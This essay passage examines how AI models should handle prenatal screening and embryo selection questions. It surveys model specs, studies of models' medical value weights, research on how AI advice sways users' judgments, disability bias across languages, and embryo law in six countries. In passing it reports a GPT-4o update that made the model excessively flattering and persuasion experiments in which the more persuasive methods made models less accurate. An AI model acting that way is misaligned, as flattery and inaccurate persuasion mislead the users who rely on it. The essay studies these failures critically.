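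The woman's question is harder because she asks what she *should* do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a new passage in which OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment". The model may bring up consequences she has overlooked and help her reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of her decision as her decision. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in substance, and complains that many of its new examples have answers too obvious to teach the model much about difficult cases. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model can take a side when asked. But someone who asks "What should I do?" could want a verdict, information or reassurance, and each needs a different reply.

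In the January 2026 version of its constitution for its model Claude, Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on every side of a moral divide. The company asks Claude to give balanced information and use neutral terminology on contested questions, and generally not to volunteer opinions on them. If someone asks directly, Claude may decline to share its view while admitting that it has one. Anthropic limits this reticence to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, such as the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if the answer is unwelcome. Chandak and colleagues note that Claude must also weigh, among other considerations, "people's autonomy and right to self-determination".

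Both companies therefore tell their models to give something between a balanced survey and plain information, and to make moral recommendations only if the user asks. But published intentions are weak evidence of how models behave. *SpecEval* (2025) documents significant gaps between developers' specifications and what their models do, and cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, contrary to OpenAI's rules.

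### Fifty dilemmas, twelve models

The most detailed evidence on the values that models act on comes from VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 clinical dilemmas that Chandak and colleagues put to 12 models and 25 American physicians. A language model drafted each case from a real one in the medical literature. Two physicians independently reviewed each of the 110 drafts and rejected 60. Each remaining case offers two medically reasonable recommendations that favor different values among four common in medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (fairness between the patient and others).

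The researchers labelled each recommendation as promoting a value (+1), violating it (−1) or being neutral (0). For each case $i$ and value $v$, they subtracted the second recommendation's label from the first's to get a difference $\Delta_{i,v}$. They then modelled the probability $p_i$ that a decision-maker picks the first recommendation as

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \sum_v w_v \, \Delta_{i,v}$$

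where $w_v$ is the weight that the decision-maker gives to value $v$.

In an invented example, a pregnant woman wants amniocentesis although she would never end the pregnancy, and her doctor can agree or refuse. Agreeing promotes her autonomy and refusing violates it, so the difference for autonomy is 2. Agreeing exposes her to a small risk of miscarriage and refusing does not, so the difference for nonmaleficence is −1. A doctor with a weight of 1 on autonomy and 0.5 on nonmaleficence has log-odds of 1.5 and would agree about 82% of the time. If we swap the two weights, the log-odds are 0 and the doctor would agree half the time. Chandak and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from observed choices in all 50 cases to the weights that best explained them, and then converted those weights into shares that add up to 100%.

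In 82% of the cases, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten, and models' recommendations did not vary more on the cases that divided the physicians. The average correlation between a model's variability and the physicians' disagreement was −0.005, with individual models ranging from −0.18 to 0.29. Rewording the cases changed fewer than 9% of the recommendations, while reversing the ethically important details changed 23%, so the recommendations depended on the substance of a case and not just its phrasing.

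The models' explanations varied more than their recommendations. On average, the models mentioned 86% of the values at stake on the two sides before choosing. They scored lower on how evenly they covered these values, and Chandak and colleagues suggest that models may spend more words on the values that support their recommendation. A reader could easily mistake such a reply for a balanced one.

Most models' priorities fell within the range found among individual physicians. The exceptions were GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. GPT 5.2's result fits poorly with the emphasis on users' freedom in OpenAI's Spec, although the researchers had told every model to answer as an experienced physician.

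These results provide little direct evidence about embryos or prenatal tests, because reproductive medicine and genetics are only two of the many fields that the 50 cases cover. All the cases were in English, and the physicians were volunteers, recruited mainly through American academic hospitals. Even without an instruction to choose, about 99% of replies recommended something. But each case still came with two ready-made recommendations, whereas the woman with the screening result has several options and some time.

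The estimated priorities also depend on the labels. When other physicians relabelled the cases, pairs of them agreed only 59% of the time, and the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for just 2 of the 12 models. The findings about which models were closest to and furthest from the physicians changed less.

Criticizing the model for its lack of variation is also problematic, because Chandak and colleagues compared ten answers from one model with single answers from 25 different people. A doctor who saw the same case ten times would probably give the same advice each time too, and a patient would be alarmed if the advice changed. Consistency is a concern only when one adviser replaces many who would have given different advice.

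### One adviser for millions

Chandak and colleagues call that danger a "deployment monoculture". The 12 models varied about as much as the physicians did, but this doesn't help a woman who consults only one model.

Opinion will narrow only if people also follow the advice. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, tested this with the trolley problem, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had argued for the sacrifice on some occasions and against it on others. The researchers showed 767 Americans one of these answers, then asked for their own judgement. Participants moved towards the advice they had read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it, yet 80% believed they would have judged the same way without the advice.

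In a 2025 follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, the same team found that people followed advice as readily without reasons as with them. This was also true when the researchers attributed the advice to a human moral adviser. They suggest that any advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma, and that chatbots make advice easier to get. If they are right, adding reasons to a recommendation for the woman in the second question would do little to protect her independence.

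A biased assistant can also influence people without giving explicit advice. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, and both their texts and their answers to a later survey leaned towards that side. The largest experiments, described in Hackenburg and colleagues' *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), involved almost 77,000 people in the UK and 19 models. The models changed political opinions most effectively by filling their replies with information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. These models had instructions to persuade, so an ordinary default answer should have a smaller effect.

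Direct evidence of narrowing comes mostly from studies of writing. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had 118 people in India and the United States write about topics such as food and festivals, some with AI suggestions. The suggestions made the two groups' texts more alike, mainly by making the Indian participants' writing more American.

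None of these experiments involved a pregnancy. Judging a runaway trolley has no consequences for the participant, whereas a woman deciding about her own pregnancy may have a partner, a doctor and beliefs she has held for decades. Her decision is probably harder to shift than a judgement about strangers. But if an assistant's leaning changed the decisions of 2 in every 100 women, and 50,000 women asked, it would change 1,000 decisions without any individual conversation looking suspicious.

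The evidence is strong enough to count against making a moral recommendation the default, but it doesn't show that AI assistants have already narrowed opinion about disability or genetic selection. A balanced survey could even broaden opinion. A woman whose doctor, family and friends all expect her to end the pregnancy may learn from an assistant that many women continue, and why. There is still a risk that millions of people will learn the same short list of options and the same two or three reasons for each.

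### Why a balanced answer still takes a position

The order of that list may matter, since the experiment by Furrer and colleagues suggests that people who consider the concerns first are less likely to approve. A developer could randomize the order for each user. Each woman would still see one side first, but the assistant would no longer push all of them in the same direction.

Word choice is harder to randomise. Several common phrases in medical writing contain a judgement that the writer may not have intended:

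| Common wording | Possible alternative | What the common wording suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of Down syndrome | Chance of Down syndrome | The condition is a bad outcome |
| Chromosomal abnormality | Chromosomal condition | The child would be defective |
| Suffers from Down syndrome | Has Down syndrome | The person is in distress |
| A healthy baby | A baby without Down syndrome | A child with the condition is ill |

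The National Health Service in England reports prenatal screening results for Down syndrome as "higher chance" or "lower chance". But "chance" isn't perfectly neutral either, because a woman who dreads the diagnosis may feel that the assistant is playing down her fear. And "risk" is the right word for a heart defect that could kill a newborn, whatever one thinks of Down syndrome. Sometimes no neutral word exists. "Baby" suggests one view of abortion and "fetus" another, so an assistant might do best to use whichever word the woman uses.

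Disabled people have found subtler problems than vocabulary. For *"I wouldn't say offensive but..."* (2023), Gadiraju and colleagues held 19 focus groups in which 56 disabled people questioned a chatbot about disability. Participants seldom saw open abuse, but they noticed portrayals that a filter for insults would miss, such as disabled characters who were sad and waiting for help, or who served as an inspiration to everybody else.

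*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) later tested 21 models, many more than the earlier test, on pairs of everyday questions that differed only in whether they mentioned a disability. Replies to questions that mentioned one had a more negative tone, contained more stereotypes and included more factual errors. The errors matter most, because a developer might accept a more negative tone as a matter of taste but cannot defend giving disabled users more false information. The study didn't cover prenatal advice, so it doesn't show how models answer questions like the woman's, but it gives developers a reason to run the same comparison on them.

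The user's phrasing can also affect the answer. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral questions, so opposite wordings of a question could produce opposite advice. An assistant that answers "no" to both "Should I end the pregnancy?" and "Should I continue the pregnancy?" gives contradictory advice about the same decision, which doesn't help the woman making it.

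Deciding what counts as a side is also difficult. A reply modelled on the public argument over abortion would present one camp that supports the right to end a pregnancy and one that opposes it. It would leave out Asch, who supported abortion rights but criticised routine testing for disability, and the German parents who valued a diagnosis because it gave them time to prepare. In the 2025 versions of its Spec, OpenAI told the model to give each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. But evidence cannot rank values, and measuring acceptance across a whole population again gives people with Down syndrome almost no influence.

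Stray (2025) argues in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that the concept of "objectivity" is too incoherent to be useful, and that accuracy isn't enough because a writer can deceive people using only true facts. He proposes a test he calls maximum equal approval. As many people as possible on each side should say the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who say so should be the same on every side. Suppose 85% of women who ended a pregnancy after a diagnosis consider one draft fair, but only 45% of those who continued the pregnancy do. A second draft gets 65% from both groups. The second draft is better under Stray's test, even though both drafts average 65% if the groups are equal in size.

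This is better than relying on an editor's guess about what sounds balanced, and a developer could carry it out. But someone still has to name the sides beforehand. If the developer tests a draft only on supporters and opponents of abortion, it could pass even if most people with Down syndrome find it insulting. The developer could solve that by treating people with Down syndrome as a separate side, but doing so requires a value judgement that the developer should state openly.

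### Asking the public

Developers can try to share such judgements with the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. Participants proposed rules and voted on one another's proposals, and the researchers kept the rules that had support across groups with different opinions. They then trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's. The two sets of rules overlapped by about half. Under one of the public's rules, responses should be accessible, flexible and understanding of people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias than the other model on a standard test of social stereotypes and performed about as well on language and mathematics.

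The method keeps statements that different groups agree on and drops those that divide them, which limits its use in disputes like this one. Nearly everyone can support being understanding towards disabled people, but that rule doesn't settle whether an assistant should mention abortion first, last or only when the woman does.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a method for divisive questions and a trial of it with 500 Americans. One test question came from an imaginary Christian girl who was considering an abortion and asked what to do. A chatbot interviewed participants about what an adviser should pay attention to when talking to her, rather than having them vote on abortion. They then judged which considerations were wiser in her situation. About 89% felt well represented by the process, and a similar share considered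 the result fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest. The method collects views on how to advise someone, which most surveys about genetic technology do not. However, feeling represented is a modest test, and probably few of the 500 had faced such a decision after a prenatal diagnosis.

OpenAI consulted the public on the Model Spec in 2025. It asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank alternative replies to questions that involve values, then compared their rankings with those the Spec implied. The rankings mostly matched, and where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some changes and rejected others. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* attribute several clarifications in the September 2025 version to this process, which the company calls collective alignment. The clarifications concerned the Spec's safety boundaries and its section on seeking the truth together with the user, which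 covers objectivity, among other things.

A consultation like this gives the public some influence, but the company still chooses the questions and decides which answers to act on. Like a national survey, it is also probably too small to include anyone with Down syndrome, or more than a handful of women who had recently received a prenatal diagnosis. Constantin reports that OpenAI has again asked the public where they disagree with the balance in the October 2026 Spec, but an open invitation like that mostly reaches people who already follow AI policy. To set a default for the woman's question, a developer would do better to recruit people with Down syndrome, parents, and women who continued or ended a pregnancy after a diagnosis, show them several complete replies, and publish which ones each group considered fair.

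## Adapting the answer to a country or culture

A couple in London who ask about IQ predictions for their embryos need different information from a couple in Los Angeles. American companies sell the predictions, but British clinics are not allowed to use them to choose an embryo. Few people would object to an assistant telling each couple what applies to them. Letting the country also influence what the assistant recommends is more contentious.

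### Four layers of localization

Localization can mean changing the language of a reply, its legal and practical information, its examples and manner, or its moral stance, though developers often talk about it as one step. These changes don't have to go together. For example, a Turkish-speaking woman in Berlin may want a reply in Turkish but need information about German law.

**Language.** A woman who got her screening result yesterday will probably understand the difference between screening and diagnosis best in her first language. But a translator can add or lose a word's associations. In Chinese, for example, *yousheng* is an everyday public-health term for having healthy babies and also the root of the word for eugenics.

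The opinions a model expresses can also change with the language. In *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) gave 13 models the 62 statements of a political questionnaire in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi, and compared the answers with those in English. The answers mostly leaned to the liberal left, but they were more authoritarian in the Pakistani languages. An automatic classifier scored the replies, and it may work less well in Balochi than in English. Still, a developer who translates an assistant could change its moral stance without noticing. Developers can check for this by asking about a Down syndrome result in English and in Urdu, translating the Urdu reply into English, and comparing which options each reply mentions and in what order.

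**Legal and service information.** The case for adapting the answer is strongest for this layer, because a couple who don't know the law can waste thousands of dollars or ask a doctor to commit an offence. The arguments against it are practical. The assistant may assume the wrong country or rely on an outdated law, and users may take "this is illegal here" to mean "this is wrong". The assistant should therefore say which country's law it is describing and how recent its information is.

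An assistant can adapt its examples and manner to the user's country or culture. It can mention a local Down syndrome association, explain the allowance that Israel pays to parents of disabled children, or be more or less formal. But it relies on a stereotype if it assumes that an Indian woman's mother-in-law will help her decide. Its manner can also express a moral view. Opening with "I'm sorry" may be polite in many places, but it implies that the screening result is bad news.

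**Moral stance.** The best argument for localizing this layer is that no default is culturally neutral. Wertz considered non-directive counselling a peculiarity of English-speaking countries, so an assistant that sets out the options and declines to advise may be exporting an Anglo-American custom. Where patients expect a recommendation, this may seem evasive or cold. A few American and Chinese companies also set the defaults for most of the world, and other countries have good reason to want a say.

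But this argument shows only that the default has a cultural origin, not that the majority view in the user's country would suit her better. If an assistant leaned towards continuing the pregnancy when advising a woman in Lima and towards ending it when advising one in Copenhagen, neither woman would know that her location had affected the advice. And where most people look down on disabled people, an assistant that adopted the local view would repeat that prejudice to the people it harms.

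### Embryo law in six countries

*Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) compared the rules in ten countries where IVF is common. Only the United States had no specific regulation of embryo testing beyond the opinions of professional societies. The table combines this comparison with information about Singapore and Israel, which Ishii did not cover.

| Country | Polygenic scores, including IQ | Other embryo testing |
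|---|---|---|
| United States | No specific regulation | Largely up to clinics and patients |
| United Kingdom | Unlawful | Only for purposes listed in the law |
| Germany | Probably not permitted | A crime, with two medical exceptions |
| China | Probably not permitted | For listed types of disease, with no sex selection for non-medical reasons |
| Singapore | Not permitted | Chromosome counts in a pilot at public centres |
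| Israel | Reportedly illegal | Available for serious genetic disease |

"Probably" is Ishii's interpretation of rules that don't mention polygenic scores. The entry for Israel is based on an undated news story reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, so an assistant should tell an Israeli couple to check with their clinic.

A test can be legal in the United States without having medical support. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in January 2026 that clinics should not use polygenic screening at this time. An assistant that told the couple in Los Angeles only that the test is legal would leave out this conclusion, which they would probably want to know.

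Britain has the most explicit position. Peter Thompson, chief executive of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates fertility clinics, explains in *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence* that the law permits embryo testing only for specified purposes, and polygenic screening fits none of them. Couples cannot get round this by having the analysis done abroad, because a British clinician who used the results to choose an embryo would be acting unlawfully. The Progress Educational Trust's *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P* reports that couples have tried to do so.

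The London couple therefore need to know about each step separately. An American company may sell them a score, but their clinic can't use it, and Thompson adds that data protection law gives them no automatic right to the embryo's raw genetic data. "You can't get this in the UK" would be too short an answer, and a list of American sellers could lead them to buy something useless.

German law bans genetic testing of embryos before transfer, with two exceptions. Section 3a of the Embryo Protection Act, which the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Regelung der Präimplantationsdiagnostik* (2011) added, sets a penalty of up to a year in prison or a fine. Testing is allowed if the parents' genes create a high risk of a serious hereditary disease, or if it looks for damage that would probably cause a stillbirth or miscarriage. Even then, the woman must consent in writing after counselling, and an ethics committee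 must approve. A test for IQ clearly falls outside both exceptions.

In Germany, the harder question is which diseases count as serious. The Federal Administrative Court held, in a ruling reproduced by Omnilex (2020), that committees must decide each case separately, taking into account short life expectancy, severe symptoms and poor treatability. In doubtful cases, they must also consider other burdens on the woman or couple connected with the genetic condition. *Ready for polygenic risk scores?*, a comparison of European rules, contrasts this with the British and Dutch practice of approving conditions centrally. An assistant can therefore tell a British couple whether the regulator has approved testing for their condition, but it can tell a German couple only what the committee will consider.

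Clinics in China carried out about 1.1 million IVF cycles in 2019. The country's main rules on embryo testing date from 2001 and 2003, but the State Council's 2025 regulation on testing new biomedical technologies in patients and bringing them into medical practice took effect on 1 May 2026. Developers who rely on the older rules should check whether the new regulation changes the position on embryo scoring.

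Singapore restricts even chromosome counting, which is common in American clinics. According to the Ministry of Health's *Data on Pre-implantation Genetic Testing in Past Three Years*, women in the public pilot qualify for a subsidised test if they are at least 35 and have had repeated failed transfers, pregnancy losses, or embryos or fetuses with chromosomal abnormalities. By the end of January 2026, 303 women had used it.

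#### The British rule and the Deaf couple

Britain also restricts selecting for disability. According to the official notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* (2008), clinics may not prefer an embryo known to have a genetic abnormality over one not known to have it if the abnormality carries a significant risk of a serious disability or illness. The same rule applies to egg and sperm donors. Wellcome Genome Campus' *Reproductive liberty and deafness* (2008), which asked Parliament to amend or delete the clause, said the clause was meant to stop people from selecting deaf donors in order to have a deaf child.

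If tests show that one of the Deaf couple's embryos will be deaf and another hearing, a British clinic that regards deafness as a serious disability can't choose the deaf embryo over the hearing one. If every embryo will be deaf, this rule doesn't prevent a transfer, because there is no unaffected embryo to pass over. Under the rule's wording, an untested embryo counts as one "not known" to have the condition. The rule doesn't apply to a couple who conceive without a clinic's help.

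German law would probably stop the couple earlier. It permits testing only when there is a high risk of serious disease, so they would have to ask an ethics committee to approve a test meant to avoid the condition they want. In the United States, no federal rule specifically forbids the choice, but the couple would have to find a willing clinic.

An assistant advising a couple in Britain should tell them that clinics there may not choose a deaf embryo over a hearing one. It should not present this rule as a moral verdict, because the view that people shouldn't choose a deaf embryo is contested, even if Parliament shared it in 2008.

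### OpenAI's policy and nationally aligned assistants

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out what the company will and won't change for a particular country. Few countries can build the most advanced models themselves, and OpenAI says governments want versions of them adapted to local languages, laws, norms and values. The company offers this through its OpenAI for Countries programme.

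In OpenAI's consumer products, such as ChatGPT, localization may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires the model to leave something out, the model must tell the user in each affected reply what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. It must also identify anything it has added. Further limits apply to every deployment, including government ones. For example, OpenAI says it won't allow its models to be used for persecution, mass surveillance or undermining human autonomy.

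This policy permits the first three layers of localization, as long as the facts and their balance stay the same. It is less clear about moral stance. OpenAI wants local systems to reflect "cultural norms and values", and two replies can contain the same facts while one presents ending the pregnancy as the normal next step. OpenAI's rule on objectivity should prevent that in ChatGPT. But the commitments on facts and omissions cover OpenAI's own consumer products, so a health ministry building an assistant on an OpenAI model might not have to follow them.

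The rule on omissions would matter to the woman with the screening result if her country restricted information about abortion, as Ireland did until 2018. She would learn that the assistant had withheld something about abortion services for legal reasons. That is much better than silence because she would know to ask elsewhere, but she would still lack the information and might have little time to find it.

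In OpenAI's first example, the company is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. This is a modest adaptation that may help a history student without requiring anyone to decide what Estonians think about disability.

Chinese law goes further and, since 2023, has required generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". A Chinese company therefore can't leave its assistant's moral stance unadapted, at least on subjects the government considers sensitive.

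Magisterium AI, a religious assistant that the company Longbeard launched in 2023, answers questions from Catholic documents and cites them. A woman who asks it about her test result has chosen to seek the Church's teaching and can see where the answer comes from. If a general assistant gave her the same answer because she lived in Poland, she would not have made that choice. A religious assistant should still give her accurate medical facts, and it should not imply that the Church's teaching is her country's law.

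### Chinese rules and eight models

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*, tested how well assistants follow China's reproductive rules. They took 168 articles from the country's Civil Code and five health ministry documents, and used a language model to write realistic cases in which someone breaks one of these rules. The cases were written from the viewpoints of patients, donors, medical staff and ethics committee members. Two ethicists reviewed the 1,122 drafts and discarded 136, leaving 986 questions, of which 80 were multiple-choice and 906 were open-ended.

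A fine-tuned version of the same language model then graded the open answers. It marked an answer as unsafe if it contained a factual error, contradicted Chinese rules, encouraged illegal or unsafe behaviour, or left out a necessary warning. Answers that passed could earn points for things such as showing empathy or citing a relevant rule or principle.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Answers that earned the citation point |
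|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, large | 3.75% | 736 of 906 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.75% | 157 |
| Jingyiqianxun, a medical model | 6.07% | 311 |
| Qwen 2.5, large | 12.58% | 76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16.00% | 7 |
| Doubao | 17.77% | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, small | 17.88% | 33 |
| DeepSeek R1, small | 29.91% | 86 |

A model's country of origin did not predict its results well. Claude gave fewer unsafe answers than five of the six Chinese models and had the best multiple-choice score, at 71% correct. Size seems to have mattered more, since the small version of DeepSeek R1 gave unsafe answers about eight times as often as the large one.

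The smaller differences between models mean little because the automatic grader was wrong about 10% of the time on whether an answer complied with the rules and 12% of the time on whether its guidance was safe. DeepSeek and Claude, for example, differ by only nine answers. Xu and colleagues tested the models between July and September 2025, and newer models have since replaced them, so the study's method is now more useful than its ranking.

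That method combines two kinds of failure. In one case, an infertile couple planned to use sperm from the wife's brother, and one of the best-performing models approved and encouraged them, which is bad advice in any country. Another question concerned the Chinese rule that clinics may use one donor's sperm to impregnate at most five women. Britain's limit is ten families, so a model that gave the British figure would be right for a user in Britain but wrong for one in China. Developers need to score these failures separately, because better medical reasoning would help with the first, while the second requires up-to-date legal information and the user's location.

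### Following a state's rules and serving its people

Xu and colleagues describe their test as measuring alignment with Chinese ethical regulations. How far is that also alignment with Chinese people?

There is a reasonable case for treating the two as related. An assistant that encouraged a couple to break the local law could get them or their doctor into serious trouble. In a democracy, the law also has some claim to represent the public, since voters can replace lawmakers. A joint parliamentary committee examined the British rules on embryo testing, and it probably gave them more thought than most survey respondents give their answers.

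But the surveys described earlier show that a country's laws can conflict with its people's opinions. Most Singaporean respondents were inclined to use embryo selection for a child's education, although Singapore doesn't permit it. Only a minority of Americans approved of screening embryos for intelligence, although companies in the United States openly sell it. If developers inferred people's values from the law, they would make the assistant too cautious in Singapore and too enthusiastic in the United States.

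This mismatch doesn't prove that Singapore's law is wrong. The respondents imagined a free and safe service, and a government may have good reasons to keep a less reliable one off the market. For example, Haining and colleagues note that the scores are less accurate for people without European ancestry. They also warn that wealthy couples may go abroad to get around a ban.

Some rules exclude people who had little chance to influence them. China's 2003 rules bar single women from assisted reproduction. An unmarried woman in Beijing sued a hospital that had refused to freeze her eggs, and she lost her final appeal in 2024. An assistant could accurately explain the rule to her, but if it told her she was wrong to want children without a husband, it would be taking the state's side against her. It might serve her best by telling her how clinics abroad treat single women, yet a grader like the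 one in this study could mark that answer as encouraging her to evade the rules.

An assistant should know the rule, state it and explain what could happen to someone who breaks it. It shouldn't present the rule as the user's own moral view or as what "people in your country" believe.

### How disabled people in India and the United States judge the same words

If the law doesn't settle what people value, a model built in the country might be a better guide. *Disability Across Cultures* (Phutane and Vashistha, 2025) tested this for ableism, meaning prejudice or discrimination against disabled people. The researchers asked 175 disabled people, 130 in the United States and 45 in India, to rate 100 social media comments from 0 to 10. Of the comments, 85 were ableist. Eight models rated the same comments. Four were American (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1), and the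 researchers classed the other four as Indian (Krutrim, Nanda, Gajendra and Airavata).

The Indian raters gave the 85 ableist comments an average ableism score of 7.0, compared with 8.6 from the American models and 6.1 from the Indian models. Phutane and Vashistha conclude that American models overrate ableism and Indian models underrate it. They attribute the American models' higher scores to Western ideas of harm.

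That explanation is only partly convincing, because the disabled Americans gave an average of 6.5. The American models were therefore even further from disabled people in their own country than from those in India. The Indian models also differed widely from one another. Nanda and Gajendra both scored about 7.0, almost the same as the Indian raters, while Airavata scored 4.0. Three of the four Indian models are modified versions of Meta's Llama, so "Indian" here mostly refers to American models with further training.

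Cultural differences are clearer in the ratings of individual comments than in the averages. The Americans rated "It's amazing how positive you are!" 5.3 for ableism, and many found such praise condescending. The Indians rated it 1.6 and mostly took it as encouragement. The difference was reversed for "Are you sure your partner loves you?" The Americans rated it 0.7 because they considered it rude but hardly ableist, since someone could say it to anybody. The Indians rated it 8.1, and one explained that such comments make disabled people wonder whether a partner stays out of pity.

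An assistant that praised a disabled Indian user's resilience might therefore please her but annoy an American. But the Indian raters also strongly disliked pity, and some mentioned caste, class and the treatment of women, which the models' answers left out. A model can match a country's average score and still misrepresent its people's views. Two of the Indian models even gave answers agreeing with comments that depression or autism isn't a disability, a view that Indian raters firmly rejected.

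Adding India to the models' prompts made little difference. Only Nanda's ableism scores changed significantly, falling from 7.0 to 6.7. A developer who adds "the user is in India" to an assistant's instructions shouldn't assume that this has adapted its answers to India.

Switching to Hindi had a much larger effect. Phutane and Vashistha report that all the models were more tolerant of ableism in Hindi, although in their detailed results this pattern is far more consistent for the American models than for the Indian ones. The American models rated "What is wrong with you?" at 8.3 for toxicity in English and 3.2 in Hindi. Translation may explain some of that drop, because the Hindi sentence can also mean "What is troubling you?" But the Indian raters' scores were similar overall in both languages. So a Hindi-speaking user may get weaker protection from insults than an English-speaking one.

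Hindi also has a casual and a formal "you". The raters often read casual comments as coming from a close friend and found them less toxic, whereas Llama and Claude judged casual comments more harshly than formal ones. An assistant isn't a close friend, so the formal "you" is probably safer in a conversation about a prenatal result unless the user prefers the casual one.

The study's 45 participants, recruited online and through personal contacts and disability organisations, can't represent the more than 60 million disabled people in India. The models it tested from large American companies are all several generations old. Rating hostile comments is also a different task from advising a pregnant woman, though the results do suggest that a developer who used an American model to grade an Indian assistant could be applying the wrong standard.

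### What happens when an assistant guesses

Suppose an assistant has to guess whether a user would be more than 50% likely to use embryo selection, and it knows only whether the user lives in Singapore or the United States. The surveys put the share at 58% in Singapore and 38% in the United States. An assistant that localizes its guess would answer "yes" for every Singaporean and "no" for every American. If equal numbers of people ask from each country, the errors are:

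| Guess | Wrong in Singapore | Wrong in the United States | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country's majority view | 42% | 38% | 40% |
| "No" for everyone | 58% | 38% | 48% |
| "Yes" for everyone | 42% | 62% | 52% |

Localization is only 8 percentage points more accurate than the best single guess, and it is still wrong about two people in five. All of the improvement comes from Singapore, because the guess for Americans stays the same. If Singaporeans made up only 2% of users, localization would reduce the error from 38.4% to 38.1%.

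If a share $p$ of a country's people would say yes, guessing the majority view is wrong for a share equal to the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. Adapting answers by country therefore works well only if both countries differ a great deal and people within each country mostly agree. With 90% support in one country and 10% in the other, it would cut the average error from 50% to 10%, but opinion on genetic selection is rarely so neatly divided.

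An assistant that guesses people's views from their country will often be wrong about the same minorities each time. In Singapore, Indian respondents were on average less willing than Chinese respondents to use embryo selection, so an assistant that guessed "yes" for all Singaporeans would probably be wrong more often about Indians. If it also followed the national majority on other questions, members of a minority could keep getting advice that suited somebody else. Giving everyone the same default advice can also suit a minority badly, but then the assistant doesn't imply that it adapted the advice to people like them.

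A developer might respond by localizing more finely, with one guess for Chinese Singaporeans and another for Indian Singaporeans. This could reduce errors, but it would treat a person's ethnicity as evidence of what she wants for her child. That is a bad idea, because the same reasoning would justify tailoring advice to income. Haining and colleagues found that the average likelihood was 65% in households earning at least S$10,000 a month and 54% in households earning less. This 11-point gap is nearly as large as the 14-point gap between Singapore and the United States. Yet hardly anyone would want an assistant to recommend embryo selection more warmly to the rich because rich people tend to like it. Guessing from nationality involves the same reasoning, though it may feel more respectable.

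Nearly a third of the people living in Singapore are neither citizens nor permanent residents, and the survey excluded them. An Indian engineer who works there might write to the assistant in English and plan to have IVF in California. Her location, language, nationality and clinic point to different countries. The clinic's location matters most for legal information, and the assistant can ask where it is. The assistant can't tell from any of these four facts whether she wants a polygenic score.

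The guess would be less harmful if it affected only which local services the assistant mentioned first, because she could easily correct that. A guess about her values is harder to notice. She might read a reply that described embryo selection as a sensible investment in a child's education and never learn that the assistant would have given a more sceptical one if she had been in Ohio.

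## Deferring to the person who asks or to professionals

An assistant that can't tell whether the engineer in Singapore wants a polygenic score can let her decide. Genetic counsellors have tried to work this way for decades, and their experience shows that it takes more than giving information and staying out of the decision.

### How non-directive counselling works

The American geneticist Sheldon Reed coined the term "genetic counseling" in 1947. It replaced older terms such as "genetic hygiene". Wertz and Fletcher explain in *Counseling* that the field's founders wanted to avoid accusations of coercion. Earlier in the century, Sweden, the United States and many other countries had sterilised people whom officials considered unfit to reproduce, and Nazi Germany had murdered disabled patients. Clarke and Wallgren-Pettersson (2018), in *Ethics in genetic counselling*, conclude from this history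 that genetic services should exist for patients and families, with any benefit to the population only a by-product.

A counselling session for the woman with the screening result might go as follows:

1. The counsellor asks what she wants from the conversation and what she has understood so far.
2. The counsellor explains the result. Clarke and Wallgren-Pettersson put the share of correct positive results for Down syndrome at about 80% when the DNA blood test is the first screening in a standard-risk pregnancy, and at least 90% when it follows an earlier screening that raised the chance.
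3. They discuss the condition and the diagnostic tests, including the option of having no further test.
4. The counsellor asks "what if" questions. How would she feel if amniocentesis confirmed the result, or if it caused a miscarriage?
5. She decides. The counsellor explains any later results and helps her find support.

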